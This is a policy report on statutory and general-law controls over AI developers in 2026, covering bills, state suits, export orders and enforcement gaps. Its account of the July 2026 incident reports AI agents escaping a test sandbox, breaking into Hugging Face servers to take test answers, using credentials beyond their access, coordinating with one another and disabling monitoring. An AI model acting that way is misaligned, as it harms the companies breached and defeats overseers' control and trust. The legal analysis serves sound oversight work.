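# Statutory controls on AI systems and their developers, and how enforcement suffers without them

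## Statutes, regulators and what enforcement requires

A statutory control on artificial intelligence (AI) is a power or duty in legislation that binds AI developers or limits what their systems may do, and that a public authority or court can enforce. Examples include a duty to report serious incidents and a minister's power to order a system switched off. The European Union, South Korea and a few US states have enacted such controls for the most capable AI systems, but the US Congress has not. When an OpenAI model broke out of its testing environment in July 2026, AI in the United States was subject only to state laws and general-purpose statutes, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

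Supporters of new legislation conclude that, without a statute, authorities have little to enforce against a developer. This is partly true by definition, since they cannot impose a fine unless a law allows it. The harder cases are those where a law exists but the authority lacks the staff, evidence or technical means to apply it.

### Which rules bind a developer

A statute is a law passed by a legislature. It binds everyone it covers, whether or not they agreed to it, until the legislature repeals it or a court strikes it down. Most statutes name their enforcers, who may be a regulator that can investigate and fine, an attorney general who can sue, or sometimes private individuals who can claim damages. Legislators usually leave some of the detail to an agency, whose regulations get their legal force from the statute. Writing those regulations takes time. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before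 the US House of Representatives, would give a new Commerce Department official 180 days to write three sets of rules, including one on the minimum contents of a developer's safety framework, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Until those rules existed, developers would have few specific requirements to meet.

An executive order is an instruction from a president to the government's own departments. A private company has to comply only where a statute already gives the department power over it, and the next president can withdraw the order. In mid-2026, a US executive order set up federal reviews of new AI models, but the reviews were voluntary, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Also in mid-2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to temporarily block access to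 new models from Anthropic. Anthropic had to comply because Congress had long ago given the department power over exports.

Agency guidance is weaker still. It explains how an agency reads the law or what the agency recommends. Courts will not fine a company merely for ignoring guidance, but a judge may treat it as evidence of what a careful company would have done.

A contract binds only the parties who sign it. A government that buys an AI system can write safety terms into the purchase contract and sue, or stop paying, if the developer breaks them. The terms give the government no say over the developer's dealings with other customers, and they lapse when the contract ends.

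A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law obliges a company to keep, and the company can rewrite it whenever it likes. A consumer protection agency may be able to sue if the promise misled customers, but it would be enforcing the law on deception, and the developer could avoid future suits by promising less. Commitments also cover only the companies that make them, and the least careful developer is presumably the least likely to volunteer. Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, welcomed the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies and the large companies' interest in regulation in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), but argued that only legislation could make monitors a requirement for every company.

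### What the laws cover

The developer, or "provider" in EU law, is the company that trains a model. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Capability is hard to define in law, so legislators usually use the amount of computation used in training instead, measured in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers.

California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP). As a rule of thumb, training takes six FLOP per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) per token (a word or fragment of a word in the training text). Training a model with one trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens would therefore take 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13, or about 1.02 × 10^26 FLOP, which is just above the threshold. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second without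 pause, would need nearly four months to train the model.

Some drafters prefer a monetary measure. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), another pending bill, covers systems whose computing power would cost more than $100 million at cloud prices. *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) defines AI-related development spending to include training, fine-tuning, security and evaluation.

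A law can also fail to cover internal deployment and open-weight models. Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, before or without public release. A law whose duties begin at release does not cover this use, even if the model is writing the company's software and running its experiments. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The developer cannot recall copies that others have downloaded, so an order addressed to the developer does not affect those copies.

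### Five requirements of enforcement

To enforce a rule against a developer, an authority needs five things:

1. a duty that covers the conduct;
2. an identifiable party that bears the duty;
3. information about breaches;
4. a power to intervene;
5. a sanction that outweighs the gain from the breach.

Aircraft certification normally provides everything enforcement requires. In the United States, an airliner's design needs a certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The certificate has a named holder, who must report serious defects, and the FAA can ground the fleet, impose fines or withdraw the certificate.

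Aviation also has examples of what happens when a rule or a reliable record is missing. Single-seat ultralights weighing under 254 pounds need no certificate, so someone who builds a flimsy one has broken no certification rule, even if it crashes. In 2023 airlines discovered that a London broker had sold them engine parts with forged papers. The rules on parts were clear, but the papers could not be traced to anyone who had certified the parts, and mechanics had to open engines to find out what was in them.

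The Boeing 737 MAX is the best-known case of a regulator acting on bad information. Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about a change to the flight-control software. The agency then left the software out of its report on pilot training, and two crashes killed 346 people. Three days after the second crash, the FAA grounded the aircraft in the United States. Without the legal power to do so, it could only have asked the airlines to stop flying it. In 2025 the FAA proposed fines of about $3.1 million against Boeing for later safety violations, which is less than half an hour of the company's revenue. The cap that the agency had put on Boeing's production the year before was much harder for the company to ignore.

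The economist Gary Becker set out the basic logic of sanctions in 1968. A company has a financial reason to comply only if the fine it expects, multiplied by the probability it expects of being caught, is greater than its gain from the breach. If the authority catches one breach in ten, the fine has to exceed ten times the gain. An authority with poor information catches fewer breaches, so even heavy fines deter less.

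The AI Kill Switch Act is a useful test of the same list because it has a version of every item, though each has a weak point. Reps. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026 (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). Developers would have to keep the ability to shut their systems down and report certain incidents within 15 days. The Secretary of Homeland Security could issue subpoenas, order a shutdown and impose daily fines.

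The duty depends on what counts as an incident, and the bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its flaws, and the bill limits the term to controlled environments. The bill does not define "other structured testing", so a developer's lawyer could argue that a model's escape from a test environment was still part of the test. OpenAI's model had escaped in this way a week before the sponsors introduced the bill.

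The bill covers a company only if it offers its system to outsiders and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A developer that used a frontier model only internally would be exempt, unless the Secretary used the power to redefine covered companies by rule. The bill also relies heavily on developers for information. For example, they must report when a system conceals its actions from a monitor, but they may fail to notice such concealment.

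Fines can reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. A company at the $500 million threshold earns about $1.4 million a day from its system, which is less than even the smaller maximum. The larger maximum adds up to $7.3 billion over a year, and a company with more AI revenue than that would take in more each day by keeping the system running than it could be fined. Revenue is not profit, and the Attorney General could also go to court, but a fixed daily cap deters less as the industry grows.

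Legal powers also need people to use them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this argument about a proposed pre-release check by CAISI, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models. The check would bind developers only to the extent that CAISI had enough staff and tools to keep pace with every frontier release. The think tank also regards liability for severe harms as what would give a developer's other obligations consequences. The July version of the FRONTIER Act had a similar weakness, because it could have left its regulator with every power it needed but no staff to exercise them. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on LessWrong, points out that a single line in the definitions creates the office responsible for nearly all of the bill's enforcement.

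### The law as of December 2026

A bill before Congress binds nobody until both chambers pass it and the president signs it, or Congress overrides a veto. Few AI bills have come close. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that eleven had cleared a House committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September 2026. That same month Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, sought unanimous consent for his AI Emergency Button Act, a different measure from the Kill Switch Act. Unanimous consent is a shortcut that any one senator can refuse, and the Senate blocked the bill, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

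| Law or proposal | Main content | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Safety and transparency duties for providers of general-purpose models | In force since August 2024; the European Commission's AI Office has had enforcement powers over these models since 2 August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Safety plans, incident reports | Signed 19 December 2025; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
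| Illinois SB 315 | Safety duties for frontier developers | Legislature passed it by June 2026; signature unconfirmed |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | Transparency and risk-management duties | In force since 22 January 2026, with a grace period of at least a year for fines |
| China's filing rules | Security assessment and filing for public generative AI services | In force since August 2023, as agency rules |
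| FRONTIER Act (US) | Published frameworks, outside audits, incident reports | Introduced 23 July 2026; revised version out by December; not law |
| MONITOR Act (US) | Government approval before release | Senate bill; not law |
| SAFE AI Act (US) | Government evaluators and safety standards | Discussion draft; not law |
| AI Kill Switch Act (US) | Shutdown capability and shutdown orders | Introduced 23 July 2026; not law |

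The date for New York comes from a letter by opponents of the law, including the Office of Rep. Gabe Evans. The status of Illinois's SB 315 is less certain. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* counted it as passed by June. Under the state constitution, a bill becomes law unless the governor vetoes it within 60 days of receiving it, so SB 315 should not have stayed pending into the winter. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay from July, lists it beside the California and New York laws, which suggests but does not prove that the governor signed it.

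Government agencies, as well as legislatures, can make binding law. The Cyberspace Administration of China and other agencies issued China's AI rules under powers they already held.

The enacted American laws are also milder than the proposed ones. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus around safety frameworks that developers adopt and publish, and cites the state measures as examples. In the United States, approval before release and shutdown orders appear only in bills, not in enacted laws.

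Federal law could add to the state laws or preempt (displace) them. The July FRONTIER text would have displaced state rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting for frontier developers. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republicans and three Democrats as its sponsors. By 4 December the FRONTIER Act had been revised. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the new version with MONITOR and SAFE AI and finds that none of the three would preempt stronger state laws. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who had co-led the original FRONTIER Act, was no longer formally attached to the new version, which left SAFE AI as the only one of the three with support from both parties. SAFE AI's sponsors describe it as a floor for the states to build on (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*,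 2026).

All four federal proposals will lapse if the current Congress does not enact them before it ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Enforcement would also be delayed after enactment. Under SAFE AI, the Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model, but Hashim and colleagues note that most of the other measures would not take effect for 18 months. Even if Congress passed the bill in January 2027, most of its duties would not apply until the middle of 2028.

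## What general law can and cannot do about AI incidents

General law covers all kinds of companies and includes the laws on fraud, data breaches and hacking. US authorities had to rely mostly on such laws after OpenAI's models broke into another company's servers in July 2026, because California's SB 53 defines a reportable incident narrowly.

### The July 2026 intrusion

Hugging Face runs an online platform where people share AI models and datasets. On 16 July 2026 it announced that a system of AI agents had broken into some of the computers that run its live service and spent a weekend there. AI agents are models connected to software tools to carry out long tasks with little human direction. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agents had reached some internal datasets and several credentials. The company had logged more than 17,000 of their actions and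 reported the intrusion to law enforcement. It did not yet know which model had driven the attack, and it was still checking whether the agents had reached customers' data.

OpenAI did not know at first that the agents were its own. According to its August technical report, it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as an ordinary customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's research systems. On 20 July, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials because of the attack.

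The next day OpenAI (2026) publicly took responsibility. It had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype on ExploitGym, an evaluation that measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking, to measure their maximum capability. The test environment had no direct internet access, but the models found a previously unknown flaw in the software that supplied its code packages and used it to get online. They then inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test and took them from its production database. Along the way they used four accounts on four other services.

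OpenAI saw signs of trouble weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. In late May, an internal team noticed agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. After a security alert on 27 June, on-call staff advised that the evaluation could continue. On 5 July, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of the package software. OpenAI took it offline, made repairs and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. A day later, agents were back on the internet. They went on to run their own code on 41 Hugging Face production servers and download four private code repositories (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

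### Four general laws

Merken and Scarcella explain in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (2026) that no federal statute requires AI developers in general to disclose dangerous behaviour by their models. Any federal duty to report the July incident therefore had to come from a law or regulation written for another purpose.

**Securities disclosure.** The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires a public company to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, roughly meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. A company that is still assessing an incident therefore has more time. The rule almost certainly did not apply to OpenAI, which was not yet a public company. It had filed for a stock market listing only in June, according to *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO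 Filing* (Harvey, 2026). Hugging Face is also privately owned.

Meta does have public shareholders, and Axios reported that Meta's models had also hacked real systems during testing. But an intrusion that costs a company of Meta's size very little is unlikely to be material to its investors. The SEC rule protects shareholders, so danger to other people matters under the rule only if that danger could become a significant cost to the company.

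**Breach notification.** All 50 states require a company that holds certain kinds of personal information, such as a name together with a Social Security number, to tell the people affected when someone gains access to it. Some states also require the company to tell a regulator. In July, Hugging Face was the company that held the data. It later found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Whether it had to notify anyone depends on whether those datasets contained the kinds of personal information the laws list, and neither company's account makes that clear.

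OpenAI said that the incident had not affected its own customers' data, so breach laws probably did not require it to notify anyone. These laws generally do not require a developer whose models break into another company to notify the victims, even though the developer may have committed a crime. They also do not cover stolen source code unless it contains personal information.

**Unfair or deceptive practices.** The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against practices likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It can also act against unfair practices, which cause or are likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighs. Merken and Scarcella note that the FTC could pursue a company suspected of hiding known security weaknesses or making inaccurate claims about its safeguards.

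To bring a deception case over the July incident, the FTC would need a misleading claim or omission by OpenAI about its testing or safeguards. An unfairness case requires no misleading claim, but it does require substantial injury to consumers, and the main victim in July was a business. The FTC also generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of the broad ban on unfair and deceptive practices. It has to obtain an order first and can then seek fines if the company disobeys. The FTC did publish a proposal about AI in July, but it concerned whether chatbots designed to serve "ideological objectives" might break the law, as Lau, Frame and colleagues report in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

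**Computer crime.** The main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, mostly punishes people who intentionally or knowingly access a computer without authorisation. One of its offences covers reckless damage, but the unauthorised access must still be intentional. A model is not a legal person, so prosecutors would have to prove that the company had the required state of mind, usually through its employees. Merken and Scarcella suggest the Justice Department could argue that a developer recklessly or knowingly allowed its system to commit the crime.

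The evidence for such an argument is strongest in the first week of July, when OpenAI, knowing that agents had taken over one of its systems, restarted the evaluations within two days. But OpenAI describes the models' actions as unintended and reports that its incident-response leaders had not grasped the significance of the agents' messages. A prosecutor might persuade a jury that the company was reckless. It would be much harder to show that anyone there intended a break-in at Hugging Face, and the statute requires more than ordinary carelessness.

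Florida prosecutors face a similar problem in a criminal investigation of OpenAI over a mass shooting at Florida State University. They opened it after reading the gunman's conversations with ChatGPT. In the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*, Uthmeier said that "if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder". Because ChatGPT is not a person, his office has to establish whether OpenAI itself is criminally responsible.

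### Dangerous behaviour that harms nobody yet

All four laws apply only when there has been some harm or falsehood: a loss to investors, an exposed record, a misled customer, or an intentional intrusion. A developer that discovers alarming behaviour during a test may have none of these to report.

If OpenAI had ended the evaluation for good on 5 July, probably none of the four laws would have required it to tell the government or the public what had happened. By then its agents had taken administrator control of a system on the company's own network and were trading credentials and technical findings with one another. As far as OpenAI's account shows, nobody outside the company had lost money or personal data. OpenAI did tell the maker of the package software about the flaw on 6 July, as is customary among security researchers, but the public learned of the earlier warning signs only in August.

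Such incidents seem to have been common. OpenAI acknowledged to California's investigators more than 80 cases in which it had lost control of agents during testing, and it had made only 27 of them public, according to the state's complaint as reported by Xinhua. Some of the cases may have been trivial, but a regulator with no right to be told about them cannot determine which.

OpenAI has also published findings that no general law clearly obliged it to share. In early October, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), it reported that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. California then cited the finding in its lawsuit against the company. A developer's lawyers could reasonably conclude that it is safer to publish less, which is a drawback of relying on lawsuits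 where the law does not require disclosure.

### Ofcom and the Grok chatbot

A regulator with strong powers can run into the same problem if legislators wrote its statute for a different technology. Around the start of 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, to make sexualised images of real women and children. Many of the images appeared on X, the social network connected to Grok. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January under the Online Safety Act. The Act lets Ofcom demand information and fine companies up to £18 million or 10% of their worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

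Ofcom concluded that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service, which had its own website and app. In an update in early February, it explained that the Act covers services where users share content with one another, search services, and services that publish pornography. The Act does not cover a chatbot if people can interact only with the chatbot, it does not search multiple websites or databases, and it cannot generate pornography. Ofcom could pursue X over the sharing of the illegal images, and it was considering whether xAI had broken a separate rule on age checks for pornography.

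Ofcom had investigators, a known company and the power to impose a very large fine, but no duty it could enforce covered the conduct. In February, the UK government responded by announcing an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill, then before Parliament, to bring all chatbot providers under the Online Safety Act's duties on illegal content. It also brought into force a criminal offence of creating intimate images of adults without their consent, which applies to the person who makes the image.

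American states could respond to Grok more easily because their consumer laws are less specific. Thirty-five attorneys general wrote to xAI on 23 January demanding stronger action, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*. They did not first have to decide whether a chatbot counted as a search engine.

### The argument that existing law is enough

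The American response to Grok supports a serious objection to new AI statutes. The privacy group EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* states the premise: "No law has an AI exemption." A ban on unfair and deceptive practices applies to a chatbot as it does to a used-car dealer, and legislators do not have to predict what the next model will do. A detailed AI statute may be out of date within a few years, and the companies it regulates will have helped write its definitions.

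General law also lets investigators demand extensive information from developers, more than most of the proposed AI reporting duties would require. In June 2026 New York's attorney general served OpenAI with a subpoena on behalf of 42 states. In August Alabama sent another, under its law on deceptive trade practices. The Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) orders OpenAI to produce all documents on the July intrusion and the testing that led to it, and to describe its safety measures. OpenAI must also name every employee who had raised a concern about the safety of model testing, and provide records of any other unauthorised intrusions by its models.

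The sanctions can also be large. In August, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement over teenagers' use of its platforms, which also required it to add safety measures, according to the Associated Press's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). The states won the settlement without any statute on AI, and the amount is more than twice what a developer would owe under the AI Kill Switch Act for defying an emergency order every day for a year.

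On 14 October, eight states filed suits against OpenAI that test how far this approach works for AI incidents. Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia coordinated their complaints and share outside lawyers, but each sued in its own courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that their main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims, especially to parents, that a harmful product was safe. The alleged harms include encouragement of suicide and violence, dangerous medical advice and the collection of children's data. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them.

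General law fits these claims well. ChatGPT is a consumer product, OpenAI advertised it as safe, and it allegedly hurt identifiable people. General law fits the Hugging Face incident less well. The states cite OpenAI's admissions about the incident as evidence of rogue agents, but only Iowa brings a separate count over the testing of autonomous agents. OpenAI never sold or planned to sell the prototype model that did most of the damage in July, so no consumer relied on a promise about it. The states can argue that OpenAI misled ChatGPT's customers about its safety testing in general. That argument would fail against a developer that had described its testing honestly, even if the testing was just as dangerous.

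California's suit of 16 November is a more direct attempt to apply general law to the incident. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that about 700 agents took part in the attack. He is suing under the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. A nuisance claim does not require a deceived customer, and it could lead a court to order OpenAI to change how it develops and tests its models. An OpenAI spokesperson told Boone that the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified.

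The possible penalties in California depend on how the court counts violations. The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be $400,000. If it counted one violation for each of a million misled customers, the total would be $5 billion. California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices. A developer needs at least a rough estimate of what a dangerous test would cost it to decide how much to spend on containment, but nobody can provide one in advance.

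Nuisance law is also slow and unpredictable. Local governments in California sued manufacturers over lead paint in 2000, won a $1.15 billion judgment in 2014 and settled for $305 million in 2019. Cases against AI developers have so far moved at the usual pace of litigation, which is a poor match for models that change every few months. Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026. Lau and colleagues report that the case moved to federal court in July after OpenAI argued that it rested partly on federal law. Florida did not ask for a temporary injunction until 28 September, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026).

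Until a court issues such an order, an attorney general can only ask a developer to stop. In a letter of 3 August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 colleagues warned of an imminent risk of serious harm to their citizens. They asked OpenAI to stop all evaluations of the kind that had led to the intrusion until it could show it could run them safely. OpenAI had by then voluntarily blocked ExploitGym and shut down the prototype, but the letter could not have forced it to. Only the request to preserve documents had legal weight, because a court can punish a company for destroying evidence.

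Even a successful suit binds only the defendant. An order against OpenAI would not require Anthropic or Meta to change how they test models, although both have reported similar intrusions. The attorneys general would have to sue each company separately or hope the others followed OpenAI's example. Some states are writing AI-specific rules as well as suing. Lau and colleagues report that Illinois's governor signed SB 315 into law on 6 July, which was two days before OpenAI's agents got back online.

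## Executive orders and voluntary commitments in place of a statute

While Congress debated AI bills in 2026, the White House asked developers for early access to new models, told them to report incidents and secured promises to hire outside auditors, all of which a statute might have required. Nearly all of these were requests; the exception was a June order under export law. The order took two Anthropic models offline worldwide, one of them for almost three weeks, and made later requests harder to refuse.

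| Date | What the government sought | Legal basis | Stated consequence of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 to January 2025 | Reports on training and safety tests (Executive Order 14110) | Defense Production Act | Fine or prison for wilful refusal |
| 2 June 2026 | Up to 30 days' early access to new models (Executive Order 14409) | None; voluntary | None |
| 12 June 2026 | A licence before any foreign national could use Mythos 5 or Fable 5 | Export Control Reform Act | Civil and criminal penalties |
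| 26 June 2026 | A limited first release of GPT-5.6 | None made public | None |
| 29 September 2026 | Internal controls, outside audits, board reviews | None; voluntary | None |
| 9 October 2026 | Immediate disclosure of incidents | None reported | None |
| 3 December 2026 | Dates for the September promises | None; voluntary | None |

### Why an order needs a statute behind it

The Constitution gives Congress the power to make laws. In 1952, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* that neither a statute nor the Constitution authorized the seizure, and the government had to return the mills. A president also cannot create a crime or a fine, because federal courts punish only what Congress has made punishable. An executive order on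 AI can therefore bind a developer only if an existing law authorizes it.

Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. Companies training a model with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold that California later adopted, had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, their protection of the model's parameters and the results of their red-team tests. Anyone who wilfully refused a demand under the Act risked a fine of up to $10,000 and a year in prison. Critics objected that Congress had written the Act to secure military supplies, not to supervise software.

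The Commerce Department proposed a rule in September 2024 that would have made the reports quarterly, but had not finished it when Donald Trump returned to office. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day, 20 January 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), which ended the reporting duty.

### Executive Order 14409

Trump almost did not sign his own order on frontier models, which followed Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 of Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, recount that the White House cancelled a signing ceremony in May about three hours before the start, when some company executives were already on their way to Washington. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had telephoned him that morning and reportedly said that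 people in the industry feared a "voluntary" review could become licensing. The final version cut the draft's review period from 90 days to 30.

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. It requires the director of the National Security Agency to decide which systems are "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their cyber capabilities. A developer can ask whether its model qualifies. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, and help officials choose those partners. Under Section 3(c), none of this authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

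A developer that declines to take part therefore breaks no law. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) points out that even a company that takes part can release its model before the 30 days are up and before federal evaluators have finished. Developers' reasons to take part are mostly commercial, since banks, hospitals and defence contractors may put more trust in a model that federal experts have examined.

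The Congressional Research Service says the review could leave gaps if major developers stay out, the criteria cover too few models, or the review is too short to find the risks. The order also provided no new money. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who support the review, question whether CAISI has enough staff for it, noting that companies recently released six models in three months. The classified test concerns cyber capabilities, so it is a poor way to identify a model whose main danger is that it evades its developer's control.

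### Export law against Mythos 5 and Fable 5

On 12 June, ten days after the signing, the government took a much stronger step when the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter barring foreign nationals from Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a related model on general release. The ban also applied inside the United States and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) puts the number of people affected in the hundreds of millions.

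The Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for particular exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* reports that the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop American firms from selling chips and chip-making equipment to specific customers in China. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two provisions cited in the letter to Anthropic. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other, in the export regulations, lets officials require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

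Mayer Brown, a law firm, regards this use of both provisions as unprecedented. A department rule of January 2025 had extended export controls to a model's weights (its trained parameters), though the Trump administration chose not to enforce it. The department had never treated the model itself as controlled technology. The department also treated remote use of the model as an export, although its advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 had found that giving someone access to cloud software is not an export. A pending bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought the department lacked that power. The department also turned a rule about military intelligence in a few countries into a worldwide licence requirement that covered Canadians and Britons.

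Anthropic complied anyway. A wilful violation of the 2018 Act can bring a $1 million fine and 20 years in prison, and few executives would risk those penalties to test a novel legal theory.

The government and Anthropic disagreed about the danger. Mayer Brown cites public reports that a US company had warned officials about a way around Fable's safeguards that gave access to hacking capabilities, such as finding unknown flaws and writing code to exploit them. Anthropic replied that the demonstration it had reviewed turned up a few minor, already known flaws that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. The government published neither its letter nor its evidence, so outsiders could not tell who was right. It did not accuse Anthropic of breaking a safety rule, since no federal rule defined how well a model had to resist attempts to bypass its safeguards. The Commerce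 Department had the power to intervene but no published standard for using it, whereas Ofcom, in the Grok case, could impose a large fine but had no duty to enforce that covered the conduct.

The order ended through negotiation. On 26 June a second letter allowed selected American organisations, and Anthropic's foreign staff, to use Mythos 5. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic had agreed in return to look for and fix security risks, cooperate with the government on procedures for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned that he could bring the controls back if Anthropic broke these commitments. He also announced that the government had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests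 (Bove, 2026), a standard that no export regulation defines.

The product customers got back included a new classifier, a program that screens requests for signs of hacking. Anthropic acknowledged that it would block harmless coding work more often. CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. This supports Anthropic's claim that its protections were already good, but it does not show that the bypass in June was harmless.

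### From voluntary review to de facto licensing

OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-5.6 while Anthropic's models were under restriction. On 26 June it released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said publicly that he had planned an open launch but changed the plan at the government's request. By 8 July, Axios was reporting that the administration had cleared a broad release.

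Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, calls the result a "de facto AI model licensing system" in the legal publication Lawfare, and argues the point at length in the Center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. A licensing authority sets the standard a product must meet and decides when the company may sell it. In Conner's view, officials now do both for frontier models and also choose who gets them early. The export letter served as the threat, because every developer had seen what could happen to a model that displeased the government. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, had already called the arrangement a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime" on 26 June.

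The arrangement resembles a licence more in effect than in law. OpenAI delayed a launch by about two weeks because officials asked it to. As far as the public record shows, it could have refused without breaking any law, though Commerce could then have sent it a letter like Anthropic's. It is also uncertain how much the threat of such a letter mattered. OpenAI described the limited preview as the best route to a wider release, and a company might reasonably accept a short delay to satisfy its largest potential customer.

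A true licence can also cover more than a model's public release. Officials had been reviewing the public release of GPT-5.6 Sol, but nothing known about the process covered how OpenAI tested models inside the company. The model took part in the Hugging Face break-in only days after the Axios report came out.

The White House finished its voluntary framework in early August, but officials would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August reports some details, citing people briefed at the White House. The framework covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks, but defines neither term. During the review, developers would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit their own employees'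 access and log everyone who used it. Officials from several agencies would take part, with no single office in charge.

A month later, companies still did not know how to start a review or who would examine their models. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September, one person said the definition amounted to the government telling developers "you know what I mean". Conner (2026) also asks, in *The Many Open Questions*, whether a company in the scheme may still share models with foreign governments. This matters because the UK's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before launch.

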